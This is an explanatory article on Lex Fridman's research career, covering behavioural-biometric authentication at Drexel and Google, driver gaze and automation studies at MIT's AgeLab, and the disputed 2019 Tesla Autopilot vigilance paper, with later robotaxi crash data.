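# Lex Fridman's career: from Drexel and MIT's AgeLab to podcast host

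## Drexel, Google and the problem of identifying people by their behaviour

Lex Fridman is an American computer scientist and the host of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews. He studied at Drexel University in Philadelphia, worked for half a year at Google, and since 2015 has held research posts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His degrees and posts, in order of date:

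- 2010: BS and MS in computer science, Drexel University
- 2014: PhD in electrical and computer engineering, Drexel University
- 2014: six months at Google, around the end of the doctorate
- 2015: MIT's AgeLab, a research group that studies, among other things, how people drive
- 2018: first episodes of the podcast, alongside the MIT post
- 2019: an unpaid role in MIT's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics
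- by 2022: research scientist at MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems

Research scientists at MIT belong to the research staff, not the faculty. On his MIT web page, *Lex Fridman*, Fridman gives 2015 as the year he started as a research scientist. On a paper from March of that year, he still gave his title as postdoctoral associate, a temporary post for someone who has just finished a doctorate.

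Most of his research uses machine learning, in which a programmer supplies examples and an algorithm works out a rule from them, rather than the programmer writing the rule by hand. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers of simple calculations, whose settings the algorithm adjusts until the output fits the examples. In a 2018 interview for Drexel University's *Alum Lex Fridman Visits From MIT To Lead Public “AI” Lecture*, Fridman described deep learning as "a way to teach machines to find patterns in data", a description that also fits machine learning in general. His thesis relied on older methods, and he began using deep networks in his work at Google.

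The difference between a preprint and a peer-reviewed paper will matter later. Authors post a preprint online themselves, while a journal first sends a manuscript to other specialists, who can ask for changes or advise against publication. This review takes time. Fridman and six co-authors sent *Multi modal decision fusion for continuous authentication* (2014) to a journal in December 2013, returned a revised version the following October, and had it accepted a day later. Fridman, Weber and colleagues posted *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices via Stylometry, Application Usage, Web Browsing*, a study of phone users, as a preprint in March 2015, and the journal version followed in June 2017. Review doesn't guarantee that a result is right, and plenty of preprints are sound, but readers of a preprint have only the authors' own checking to rely on.

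### The Drexel project

Fridman took all three of his degrees at Drexel. His early papers there dealt with wireless networks, covering problems such as how strongly each radio should transmit and how moving radios should plan their routes to stay in contact. Professors Moshe Kam and Steven Weber supervised his doctorate. Kam specialised in decision fusion, the theory of combining several unreliable verdicts into a better one, and Fridman's thesis largely applies that theory. Weber worked on mathematical models of networks. Fridman told Drexel University that he got his curiosity from Weber and his habit of working through a problem in small steps from Kam.

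DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the work. According to *Mobile Active Authentication via Linguistic Modalities* (Greenstadt, Kam and colleagues, 2014), the computer scientist Rachel Greenstadt led the Drexel team, with Kam as her deputy and Fridman among the researchers. Juola & Associates, a Pittsburgh text-analysis firm, also took part. The first phase, on desktop computers, ran from June 2012 to October 2013, and the second was on phones. Fridman drew on both for his thesis, which he completed in December 2014.

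A password proves who logged in, but not who is typing an hour later, when the owner has gone to lunch without logging off. Active authentication continuously checks who is using a device from their measurable habits, known as behavioral biometrics. It needs no extra equipment if the keyboard and mouse provide the evidence.

No single habit is reliable enough, so the Drexel team built several weak detectors and let them vote. Drexel University's *Active Authentication Linguistic Modalities* (2013), the final report on the first phase, explains what each one measured:

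- Keystrokes: how long a key stays down, and the interval between releasing one key and pressing the next. The interval is negative for people who hit the second key before letting go of the first.
- Mouse: the direction and curvature of its path across the screen.
- Writing style, or stylometry: word lengths, common letter pairs, small grammatical words, even how often the writer uses backspace.
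- Web browsing: how often the user visits each of the twenty most popular sites in the data.

Each detector uses only a recent window of activity. It compares that window with what it has learned about the owner and about everyone else, then classifies the user as "genuine" or "impostor". Mouse and keyboard detectors can do this within seconds, while the stylometric ones need between 100 and 1,000 characters in a window of ten or thirty minutes. A detector with too little data makes no decision.

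### How the votes combine

A simple majority would treat a good detector and a poor one alike. The team used instead a rule that Z. Chair and P. K. Varshney published in 1986, which weighs each vote by the record of the detector that cast it. The researchers obtained that record by testing the detector on data they had kept out of its training. Write P_M for the share of impostors a detector misses, and P_F for the share of genuine users on whom it raises a false alarm. Then:

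- a vote for "impostor" adds log((1 − P_M)/P_F)
- a vote for "genuine" adds log(P_M/(1 − P_F))

Each fraction compares how often the detector would cast that vote with an impostor at the keyboard and how often it would cast it with the owner there. For any detector better than guesswork the first number is positive and the second negative. If the total comes out above a threshold, the verdict is "impostor". (Fridman (2014), in *Learning of Identity from Behavioral Biometrics for Active Authentication*, his thesis, sets the rule up the other way round, with "genuine" as the positive verdict, so the labels P_M and P_F change places there. The decisions come out the same.)

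In an invented example, two detectors disagree. The first has both error rates at 0.1 and outputs "impostor", which adds log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20 in natural logarithms. The second has both error rates at 0.3 and outputs "genuine", which adds log(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. The total is 1.35. If impostor and owner were equally likely beforehand, the threshold is zero and the verdict is "impostor". Another detector with error rates of 0.3 that output "genuine" would lower the total to 0.50, so the verdict would stay the same despite a two-to-one majority for "genuine", but a third would reverse it.

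The starting odds also matter. The full rule starts the sum at the logarithm of the odds that an impostor is present. If an impostor is present in one session out of a hundred, the sum starts at −4.60, the two original votes bring it to −3.25, and the verdict changes to "genuine". Fridman concedes that nobody knows these odds for a real office, and in practice the researcher sets the threshold by deciding how many false alarms are tolerable.

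Chair and Varshney's rule is the best possible one only if the detectors err independently of each other, given who is at the keyboard. That was almost certainly not quite true at Drexel, where four of the ten detectors in the first experiment analysed the style of the same typing, in windows of different sizes. The rule counts such overlapping evidence more than once. The error rates that follow do not depend on the assumption, since the team counted actual mistakes, but a different weighting of the detectors might have lowered them.

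### What the experiments found

For that first experiment, described in *Decision Fusion for Multimodal Active Authentication* (2013), Fridman, Stolerman and colleagues set up an office with five desks and identical equipment. Over four weeks they hired five temporary workers a week, for 40 hours each, to browse, read and write. The study included 19 of them, who together produced about 1.2 million keystrokes and 10 million mouse movements. The false acceptance rate is how often the system mistook an impostor for the owner, and the false rejection rate is how often it mistook the owner for an impostor.

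| Detectors in use | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.00122 | 0.00218 |
| Without web browsing | 0.00210 | 0.00270 |
| Without writing style | 0.00728 | 0.00714 |
| Without either | 0.01020 | 0.01016 |

With everything switched on, the system let through about one impostor in 820 and rejected the owner about once in 460 decisions. The second rate is a bigger problem than it looks, because a system that made a decision every ten minutes would challenge a legitimate user about once every ten working days.

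The phone study tested the method outside the office. Fridman and colleagues recruited 200 Drexel students and employees, who used their own Android devices for at least 30 days while an app recorded the text they typed, the apps they opened, the websites they visited and their location. The equal error rate, measured at the setting where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are the same, was 5% after one minute of use and 1% after 30 minutes. Location contributed most, though the app logged it only 3.5 times an hour on average, compared with 558 keystrokes. Location helps identify people because they tend to return to the same places, and few share both a home and a workplace.

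The "impostors" in the tests were other participants' records, made on those participants' own phones in their own surroundings, so nobody in the tests used a stranger's phone. A thief who takes a phone will soon be somewhere the owner never goes, which the location detector should pick up. A flatmate who borrows it at home is much harder to detect, and we can infer little about that case from the 1% figure.

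Samples of this size can show that people's habits differ measurably and that combined detectors beat the best single one in the same group, but they can't establish an error rate for the general public. The figure of 0.00122 has so many decimal places because it is based on a great many time windows, but those windows came from only 19 people. If one person in ten behaved in a way that defeated the system, a random group of 19 would have about a one-in-seven chance of including no such person, and the experiment would not reveal the problem. With 200 people that risk almost disappears, although 200 people from one university are still not a random sample. For comparison, *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* (2018), from another grant in the same DARPA programme, covered 736 subjects, according to its subtitle.

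The Drexel researchers' web-browsing detector performed worse as the number of users grew, because the twenty most popular sites became less useful for telling people apart. In his thesis, Fridman, by then working with 67 office users, trained the system on 10 or 25 people and then added an equal number it had not been trained on. Errors rose significantly, and he concluded that the system would probably not scale up once outsiders could reach the computers. This may be acceptable in an office where the likely intruder is a colleague whose habits are already on file, but not for a phone left in a taxi.

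Privacy was another problem, because a program that records every keystroke also records passwords and private letters. Drexel University's final report recommends encrypting the data and keeping only statistics extracted from it. It also suggests tracking only the mouse when confidentiality matters most, since mouse movements do not reveal what the user wrote.

### Six months at Google

Fridman continued his authentication work during six months at Google. Drexel University says he worked there after his degree, but he was listing MIT as his affiliation on papers by March 2015, three months after the date on his thesis, so his time at Google must have overlapped with the end of his doctorate.

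At least one paper came out of that time, *Learning Human Identity from Motion Patterns* (Neverova, Wolf and colleagues, 2015), with Fridman fourth of seven authors. According to a note on its first page, the work was done at Google while Fridman and two of the other authors were there. The team studied whether a phone can recognise its owner from how they hold and move it. They used motion sensors, which the Drexel phone study had left out, among others, because they drained the battery. Google's Project Abacus had given research phones to about 1,500 volunteers, who used them as their main phones for several months. To save power, the software recorded no motion while a phone lay still.

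A deep neural network first turned the sensor readings into a compact description of the movement. The system then compared how well the last 30 seconds fitted two models, one of how people in general move their phones and one adjusted to the owner from a small sample. The score is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, as in the Drexel rule. Because each volunteer had their own phone and motion sensors have small calibration faults, the network could have learned to recognise the phone instead of the person. The team therefore distorted the readings slightly at random during training.

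The equal error rate was about 20%, against 36% for the raw sensor readings without a network. At that rate, the system rejected the owner about one time in five and accepted an impostor just as often. That is far too weak to replace a password, and Neverova and colleagues present motion as one signal to combine with others. Comparing the result with Drexel's 5% is unfair because this system used a single signal, without location, and its final test used 150 phones that had not been used to train the network. That test was much closer to the one with strangers that had caused problems for the earlier system.

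Fridman told Drexel University in 2018 that he had found Google pleasant but less challenging than he had expected. MIT offered him a post and he took it. He said he liked "the chaos of research and the academic environment", and that he valued coming up with the most interesting ideas he could, among friends and colleagues who created the atmosphere for it.

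## Research on drivers at MIT's AgeLab

At MIT, Fridman moved from identifying who is using a device to determining what a driver is doing. The AgeLab is part of MIT's Center for Transportation and Logistics, and its researchers were studying drivers just as cars began to take over some of the driving. Driver assistance systems help with steering, braking or speed while a human remains responsible. Tesla Autopilot, one of the more advanced systems, can steer and control speed for long periods on well-marked roads such as highways, but the driver must supervise it throughout.

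A driver supervising a car that drives itself only part of the time has little to do for most of a trip, but may then have to take over immediately. From 2015, Fridman studied how the car can detect whether the driver is ready to do so. Cameras can't record readiness directly, so he began with where the driver was looking. Earlier researchers had linked looking away from the road to a higher risk of accidents.

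### From face video to gaze

Eye tracking, the obvious way to tell where a driver is looking, often fails in a car. Fridman, Langhans and colleagues (2015), in *Driver Gaze Region Estimation Without Using Eye Movement*, attributed this to several causes, including sunglasses, reflections in spectacles, changing light and motion blur. Head angle is easier to measure but less precise, so they estimated which region of the scene the driver was looking at rather than the exact point.

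Fridman and Reimer (2016), in *Semi-Automated Annotation of Discrete States in Large Video Datasets*, used six regions: the road, the centre stack (the screen and controls in the middle of the dashboard), the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel, the rear-view mirror, left and right. Their software went from a video frame to one of these regions in four steps:

1. A face detector finds the driver's face.
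2. A second algorithm places 68 landmarks on the eyebrows, eyes, nose, lips and jaw. Their relative positions indicate which way the head has turned.
3. The software cuts out the right eye, reduces it to black and white, and searches for a large, roughly round blob, which it treats as the pupil.
4. A random forest, which averages the estimates of 2,000 decision trees, gives each region a probability. The most probable region is the answer.

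The ratio of the highest probability to the second highest measures the software's confidence. If "road" gets 0.60 and "instrument cluster" gets 0.06, the ratio is 10. At that level, Fridman and Reimer let the software's answer replace a human's. The software found a face in 79.4% of frames, and only 61.6% of frames passed the pupil step.

Since the pupil is so often missing, it matters how much it improves accuracy. Fridman and three co-authors measured this in a 2016 paper, *Owl and Lizard*, named after the owl, which turns its whole head to look, and the lizard, which mostly moves its eyes. On his MIT page, Fridman gives an accuracy of 94.6% over six regions with head and eye pose together and 89.2% with head pose alone, so adding eye pose halved the errors.

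Pupil detection improved accuracy more for some drivers than for others. It adds little when a driver turns their head towards the mirror, because head pose already shows the direction of the glance. But when a driver glances down at the instruments and barely moves their head, head pose alone can't distinguish that glance from a look at the road. The paper's "owlness" score, d_h/(d_h + d_p), measures the head's share of the combined head and pupil movement. Pupil detection helped most with drivers who had low scores. A car that measured only head pose would therefore make most of its mistakes with these drivers, which an average accuracy figure would not show.

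### Labelling 16 million frames

Algorithms of this sort learn from frames that people have labelled. Fridman and Reimer had 150 hours of video, about 16 million frames, of 244 drivers on highways. Two people labelled each glance independently, and a third settled disagreements. The labelling took 6,000 hours of labour, or 40 for every hour of video.

To reduce manual labelling, the researchers relied on the fact that a driver's gaze seldom changes from one frame to the next. If software can find when the gaze moves, nobody needs to label every frame in between. A change detector compares neighbouring frames for movement of the eyes, nose and pupil. The gaze classifier then tries to label the frames before and after each change, and if its confidence is too low, a person labels the five frames in question. If one change ends with the driver looking at the mirror and the next begins with the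 driver looking at the road, there has been an error, and a person labels every frame between the two changes.

The last check uses a hidden Markov model, which treats the driver's true gaze region as a hidden state that changes with certain probabilities and the classifier's output as a noisy reading of that state. For each stretch between two changes, the software calculates how probable the readings are if the gaze never moved, then divides that by their probability under the best-fitting sequence of gaze regions. A ratio of 1 means that a gaze that never moved is the best explanation. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the software labels the whole stretch automatically.

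The method reduced manual work by a factor of 13 at one setting, with an average accuracy of 99.1%, and by a factor of 84 at another, with 91.2%. That would cut the original 6,000 hours to about 460 or 70. The second setting would put many wrong labels into the data used to train later algorithms, so the first seems the better choice. Both reductions presumably apply only to footage in which the face was visible. If people had labelled by hand the fifth of frames in which the detector found no face, the method could have reduced the work by a factor of about five at most. Fridman and Reimer also acknowledge that they cannot guarantee how the method will perform on new data.

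### What six seconds of glances can predict

A driver's gaze may indicate more than where the driver is looking. To test this, Fridman, Toyoda and colleagues (2016) used 4,816 six-second samples of uneventful driving in *What Can Be Predicted from Six Seconds of Driver Glances?* The samples came from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, an earlier American project. Naturalistic driving studies record people's ordinary driving, with no experimenter in the car, for days to years.

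Human annotators had marked where each driver looked. The team reduced each sample to 25 readings, a quarter of a second apart, and tried to answer 27 yes-or-no questions from them, such as whether the driver was adjusting the radio. For each question, they trained one hidden Markov model on the "yes" samples and another on the "no" samples. They then classified each new sample according to which model gave it the higher probability, much as the Drexel system had compared "genuine" with "impostor".

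Drivers' glances helped to predict radio tuning, fatigue, talking, failure to signal and several features of the surroundings. Fatigue was probably easier to detect because closed eyes counted as one of the eight possible readings. A system in a real car would have to use a camera's estimates, which contain more errors than human labels. Fridman and colleagues recommend using glances as one input to a system with several sensors.

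According to Fridman's MIT page, this paper won a Best Paper Award in 2017 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. In 2018 he and three co-authors received an Honorable Mention there for *Cognitive Load Estimation in the Wild*, which proposed two ways to estimate the load on a driver's working memory from video. Gaze estimation can miss this load, since a driver can face the road while thinking hard about something else.

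### The MIT-AVT study

The 100-Car data came from cars without modern automation, so the AgeLab collected its own data to see how people behave with automation. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes this project, called MIT-AVT for short. The team fitted recording equipment to people's own cars for more than a year to follow how habits develop. It also lent people MIT cars for about a month to observe how newcomers learn what a system can and cannot do.

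Borrowers first had about an hour and a half of instruction and at least 30 minutes of highway practice. They filled in questionnaires before and after the month and gave an interview at the end. Owners had to put warning labels for passengers on their windows, and the team deleted any trip driven by someone who had not consented.

A small computer in the boot started and stopped with the car. It recorded:

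- video at 30 frames a second from three or four cameras, which covered the driver's face, the driver's body, the road ahead and, in some cars, the instrument cluster
- sound, from microphones in the cameras
- position from GPS, and acceleration and rotation from motion sensors
- messages on the car's internal network, such as those that show whether Autopilot is on

The team let the computer receive data from that network but disabled transmission, so that a fault or an intruder could not send commands to the car. Software later synchronized the recordings so that a researcher could match a glance to what the car was doing at that moment.

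By the 2019 version of the paper, the study had run for 37 months and collected 511,638 miles of driving and 7.1 billion video frames from 122 participants in 29 vehicles. Of the vehicles, 23 were Tesla Model S and Model X cars, and the rest were two each of the Volvo S90, Range Rover Evoque and Cadillac CT6. This is a lot of driving by a fairly narrow group, and the findings on automation are mostly about Teslas and their drivers.

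Earlier naturalistic studies had concentrated on crashes and near-crashes. Software found these by detecting sudden braking, and people labelled the few seconds around them. The 100-Car researchers also drew random six-second samples of uneventful driving for comparison, but these were too short to show how someone uses automation. A driver may switch Autopilot on, supervise it for ten minutes and switch it off before a difficult junction, all without braking hard. Fridman and colleagues wanted to know when, where and for how long drivers used the automation, so they needed data from whole trips.

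Recording whole trips produced too much video to label by hand. The collection included 2.2 billion frames of drivers' faces. At the earlier rate of 40 hours of labour per hour of video, labelling the glances alone would have taken roughly 800,000 hours. The team instead used deep neural networks to estimate the driver's gaze and posture and to identify objects on the road. The paper covers only the method of collection and leaves findings about drivers to later work.

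### Who did what, and who paid

Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at the AgeLab, managed a multidisciplinary team in which Fridman led seven computer engineers, according to the 2017 MIT News article *AgeLab researching autonomous vehicle systems in ongoing collaboration with Toyota*. Reimer's team had earlier found that voice controls took drivers' eyes off the road more than expected, and this finding contributed to a redesign of the Toyota Corolla's instruments. Fridman's group set up a camera at a busy junction on the MIT campus and used deep learning to estimate the body positions of more than 100,000 pedestrians, many of them deciding whether to cross.

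Fridman is the first of 18 authors on the MIT-AVT paper and Reimer is the last. The Advanced Vehicle Technology Consortium, founded in 2015, was behind the study, and MIT (2025) names Reimer as the consortium's founder and co-director. So Fridman led much of the computing and writing, but he did not create the programme. The consortium's members, including car makers, suppliers and insurers, paid for the research, and full members could use the data for their own purposes. The members had a commercial interest in driver assistance, although, according to the paper, they did not necessarily endorse its conclusions.

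Autoliv, which makes car safety systems, was another sponsor. In October 2017, Automotive Testing Technology International reported a two-year project in which Autoliv and the AgeLab would build a prototype car that monitored the driver's gaze, emotion, mental load, hands and posture.

The consortium continued after Fridman left the AgeLab. MIT's *Building an understanding of how drivers interact with emerging vehicle technologies* (2024) lists Reimer, Bruce Mehler and Pnina Gershon as co-directors. At its tenth anniversary in May 2025, the consortium had more than 25 member organisations and hundreds of terabytes of data, according to MIT's *Celebrating an academic-industry collaboration to advance vehicle technology* (2025). Some of the video reached outside researchers through the DriveSeg dataset. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the dataset includes 20,100 frames from the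 consortium's recordings, with pixel-level labels for 12 classes of road object.

In its 2025 announcement, MIT credits the collaboration with powering driver assistance "in millions of vehicles". Toyota's researchers claim less there, saying that the data helped them study how people use lane centring and adaptive cruise control, and that it informs future products. Their most specific example comes from research on pedestrians, the subject of Fridman's recordings at the junction. The finding that drivers and pedestrians communicate through their movements informed the use of Toyota's automated e-Palette vehicle at the Tokyo Olympics, and an international standard now includes it as a best practice.

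### The case for sharing control

Fridman drew a design philosophy from this work. In *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, which he first posted in 2018, Fridman (2019) considers driving very hard and people very good at it, and he thinks drivers and machines can cooperate, all contrary to common belief.

The industry sorts cars into six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. Fridman would replace these with two categories, shared autonomy and full autonomy, because they need different strengths. A fully autonomous car needs exceptional perception, mapping and planning, since it must handle the rarest 1% of situations alone. With shared autonomy, "good" is enough for those tasks, but the car must be exceptional at sensing the driver and communicating with them. These ratings are his own judgements and do not come from measurements. He sets out seven principles:

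1. Shared autonomy: keep the driver involved, and aware enough of the situation to control the car.
2. Learn from data: have every part of the system collect difficult cases and improve from them.
3. Human sensing: monitor the driver at least as rigorously as the road.
4. Shared perception and control: use the car's view of the road to inform the driver of what the system can and cannot handle.
5. Deep personalisation: adapt each car to its own driver.
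6. Imperfect by design: concentrate on communicating the system's flaws instead of removing them.
7. System-level experience: judge the safety and enjoyment of the whole, not the performance of single components.

The team built these into a prototype with support from Veoneer, which Autoliv had spun off in 2018. The prototype combined data from cameras facing inwards and outwards into one estimate of risk, using the decision fusion Fridman had studied at Drexel. The estimate rose when a driver kept glancing at a phone, for example, or when a pedestrian appeared while the machine was in control. The car displayed how it perceived the road, including its uncertainty, and the driver could take or return control by voice or by turning the wheel. The team proved that such a car can be built, but Fridman reports no experiment in which it made drivers safer.

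An old objection to automated driving is that people supervise machines badly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, warns that drivers lose attention because supervising is monotonous, and that many of them trust the systems too much. Fridman and his colleagues reported in 2019 that the Autopilot users they observed had stayed vigilant, a finding that led to a dispute. Reimer has doubts about Level 3 systems, which he calls "an engineer's dream and a plaintiff attorney's next yacht". These systems let drivers stop watching the road but require them to take over on request.

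Fridman favoured working with the human driver because he thought it was clearly harder to solve driving perfectly than to manage a human's trust and attention perfectly. He gave no date for full autonomy, but he and his MIT-AVT co-authors wrote that it might be decades before most cars on the road were fully autonomous.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, now offers a test of that doubt. Its taxis are Level 4, which means they do all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. Autopilot, as Fridman described it, was Level 2. Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere in any conditions, do not yet exist, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

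Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua (2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). State figures show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, although Waymo drove nearly half its miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

The IIHS researchers compared about 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024, with human driving in the same four cities. Companies had to report even minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would never report to the police, so the researchers kept only crashes that a person would normally have reported. Waymo had 64 of these, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. For crashes with injuries, the overall reduction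 was 81%.

Waymo has since published its own analysis of more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026, and reports 82% fewer injury crashes, very close to the independent figure. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a difference of 55 crashes, which implies about three instead of 58. Reimer told Sataua that the cars and their software change constantly, so data from older miles may not describe the present system well.

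On this evidence, Fridman was too pessimistic about driverless cars. The engineers he criticised for leaving the driver out of the problem have built a taxi service whose cars crash less often than human drivers do. They did this without first solving driving perfectly, which his comparison assumed was necessary. His forecast about most cars on the road still looks reasonable, because the automation widely sold to the public is Level 2, which a driver must supervise.

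Waymo's driverless cars also rely on remote staff when they have trouble, so Reimer objects to calling them "autonomous". On 11 November 2026 California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, after three had entered a construction closure and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who have to stay alert while the car drives.

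## The 2019 Tesla Autopilot study and his later posts at MIT

Fridman became widely known through *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), a paper on whether people can supervise a car that does much of the driving. Using the MIT-AVT recordings of Teslas, he and five co-authors, including Reimer and Mehler from the AgeLab, reported that the drivers they observed had never failed to respond to a difficult situation in time. They released the paper without peer review. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, quoted it on Twitter in support of Autopilot's safety, and critics objected to both the paper and Musk's use of it.

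### What the researchers measured

The 2019 study examined what it called functional vigilance, the ability to notice critical signals and to choose when to let the automation drive and when to take over. By this definition, a driver who switches Autopilot off before a confusing junction is as vigilant as one who brakes promptly when the car misreads a lane.

The AgeLab had previously measured attention by where drivers looked, whereas functional vigilance depends on whether they take over in time. Suppose a driver reads a message for three seconds on an empty highway, then takes the wheel well before some roadworks. A gaze measure counts the three seconds as inattention, even though the driver took over in time.

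The researchers started from disengagements, the moments when control passes from Autopilot back to the driver. Annotators checked each one for a "tricky situation", one that could in theory have led to a crash. When they found one, several people judged whether the driver had anticipated it or responded soon enough, continuing until they agreed. In the abstract, the researchers describe these timing judgements as subjective.

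Drivers used Autopilot for 34.8% of their miles. The annotators examined 18,928 disengagements, found tricky situations in 8,729 (46%), and judged the driver functionally vigilant in all of those. In *MIT Study*, Rei, a contributor to the news site Slashdot, gives the total distance as 323,384 miles. Drivers therefore covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot, with an average of one tricky situation every 13 miles. According to Rei's summary, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of situations and reacted rapidly in 4.5%, while 4.9% were "other". These percentages are based on 8,682 situations, a negligible 47 fewer than in the abstract.

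The authors suggest that the result arose because drivers learn through use what Autopilot can't handle, and because it has trouble often enough to keep them from trusting it too much. One participant commented under Rei's post that he had learned Autopilot coped badly when the car crested a hill, and that this accounted for many of his disengagements.

If frequent trouble keeps drivers alert, a more reliable system may make them worse at supervising it. Fewer than a quarter of the cars had Tesla's second-generation hardware, and most of the miles were on older software, so the result applies to people using a fairly unreliable Autopilot. Tesla has since replaced it with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which works on nearly all roads but still needs a driver to watch it. We can't infer from the 2019 data how well people supervise the newer system.

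### How much a perfect record proves

The failure rate could still be above zero after 8,729 cases without a failure. If drivers fail in a share p of cases, and each case is independent of the rest, the chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops below 5% when p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With n = 8,729, this gives an upper limit of 0.034%, or one failure in about 2,900 cases, with 95% confidence.

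The situations were not independent, however, because they came from a small number of people. *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* (della Cava, 2018) reports that when Reimer presented early results from nearly 20,000 disengagements in May 2018, the group was 34 Tesla owners with 22 cars, some of which belonged to couples. If the 2019 paper covered roughly the same group, each driver contributed about 257 tricky situations on average, many of them probably on the same commute. Repeated successes by the same careful driver provide very little evidence about other drivers.

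If we repeat the calculation with drivers instead of situations, the exact limit for 34 drivers is 1 − 0.05^(1/34), or 8.4%. So even if the researchers had picked their drivers at random, about one Autopilot user in twelve could be someone who sometimes fails to respond, and the study might have included none of them. Drexel's experiment with 19 office workers had the same weakness.

Starting from disengagements is probably a bigger problem. Della Cava reports that the car initiated only 0.5% of them. The driver chose to take over in all the others, and a driver who takes over because of a hazard has already noticed it. If the driver was looking at a phone and the car got through a difficult stretch by itself, Autopilot stayed on and the annotators had nothing to judge.

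Suppose that drivers meet 10,000 tricky situations, take over in time in 9,900 and miss the other 100. In 95 of those 100, the car handles the situation without help, and in five the driver grabs the wheel late. The annotators would see 9,905 disengagements with five failures, a lapse rate of 0.05%, when the true rate was 1%. These invented numbers show how the method can greatly underestimate lapses.

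A lapse that the car could not handle would have led to a late takeover or a crash, and the data contained neither. This is evidence in the drivers' favour, but crashes are rare anyway. The IIHS comparison with Waymo implies that human drivers in those cities crashed about once every 250,000 miles, so most groups of ordinary drivers would cover 112,500 miles without a crash. The 0.5% figure also counts in the drivers' favour, because the car would have given up control more often if a driver had persistently ignored Autopilot's warnings.

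### The critics

The journalist Edward Niedermeyer wrote the most detailed criticism, *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*, for The Drive. He discloses that his view of the work had been affected by Fridman blocking him on Twitter and by what he saw as a bias towards Tesla. He also says that Fridman had no space to respond in the article, and offers to publish a reply.

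Niedermeyer accuses Musk of quoting the paper "extremely selectively" and leaving out its caveats. He doesn't blame the authors, who had warned that Tesla owners tend to be keen on technology, that the sample lacked high-risk groups such as teenage drivers, and that problems might develop over a longer period. They also questioned how they had annotated tricky situations and how far functional vigilance reflects actual safety.

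The abstract limits its claim to "drivers in this dataset". MIT's project page likewise said that these drivers "appear to maintain a relatively high degree of functional vigilance". A member of a Tesla owners' forum quoted that sentence in a thread with a much bolder title, *MIT study shows humans remain vigilant on autopilot*.

Niedermeyer objects mainly to how the study recruited drivers. The researchers found owners through flyers, social networks, forums, online referrals and word of mouth, and Niedermeyer names Tesla Motors Club, a forum with many enthusiasts and investors. People who admire the company or own its shares might drive more carefully than usual in a study of its best-known feature. The participant who commented on Slashdot had seen a flyer at a Tesla service centre, and said he remembered the cameras perhaps 1% of the time. Drivers do get used to cameras over months, but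 he too had volunteered. The objection is valid when the results are generalised to other drivers, and the paper's caveat about technology enthusiasts addresses only part of it.

He also objects that people who borrowed MIT's cars had to pass criminal and driving record checks and received more training than an ordinary buyer. This matters for MIT-AVT as a whole, but probably much less for the Autopilot result, because della Cava describes the 34 Tesla drivers as owners.

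Another of his complaints is that the paper didn't test the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) findings on the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla hit a turning lorry with Autopilot on. According to Niedermeyer, the NTSB partly blamed the lack of firm limits on where Autopilot would operate and the lack of a system to monitor the driver. Fridman and his co-authors did propose monitoring both the driver and the automation. But they also suggested that drivers who tried Autopilot outside its intended conditions might become more vigilant by discovering its limits. A driver could well learn something this way, but could also be killed.

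Musk had said that serious accidents almost always involved experienced users who had become complacent. According to della Cava, one driver in Utah looked at her phone and paid no attention to the road for 80 seconds before her Tesla hit a stopped fire truck at 60 miles an hour. So the perfect record can't apply to all Autopilot drivers.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), criticised the study's method and small sample. The study did have few drivers, although it covered a large number of situations. Cummings also objects more broadly to systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. "When you have your hands free, it basically promotes you into complacency," she said in George Mason University's *From ChatGPT to Tesla’s Autopilot* (2023). A study of takeovers can't settle whether hands-free driving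 has this effect, since a driver may become complacent long before anything goes wrong.

Anima Anandkumar, then a director of research at the chip maker NVIDIA, suggested that Fridman submit the work for peer review. According to Niedermeyer, Fridman blocked her on Twitter for this and asked Tesla-friendly forums to recommend "objective" journalists to cover the paper. Fridman had posted preprints before, but the case for reviewing this one first was strong because it made a claim about road safety that went against a lot of earlier research on how people monitor machines, and it reached a large audience at once. Reviewers would probably have asked how the result varied between drivers and what the margin of error was on the 0% failure rate. A commenter under Rei's post did ask about the margin of error.

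### What later studies found

Other AgeLab researchers later studied where Autopilot drivers look. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) analysed 290 times a driver switched off Autopilot on a highway when in no particular danger. Mehler and Reimer co-authored both this paper and the 2019 one. According to the electric-car news site Electrek, the data came from MIT-AVT.

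With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time. They made fewer off-road glances related to driving and more unrelated glances down or at the centre stack. Glances down or at the centre stack lasted more than two seconds 22% of the time, long enough for a car at 65 miles an hour to travel about 58 metres. Drivers didn't make up for this with longer looks at the road.

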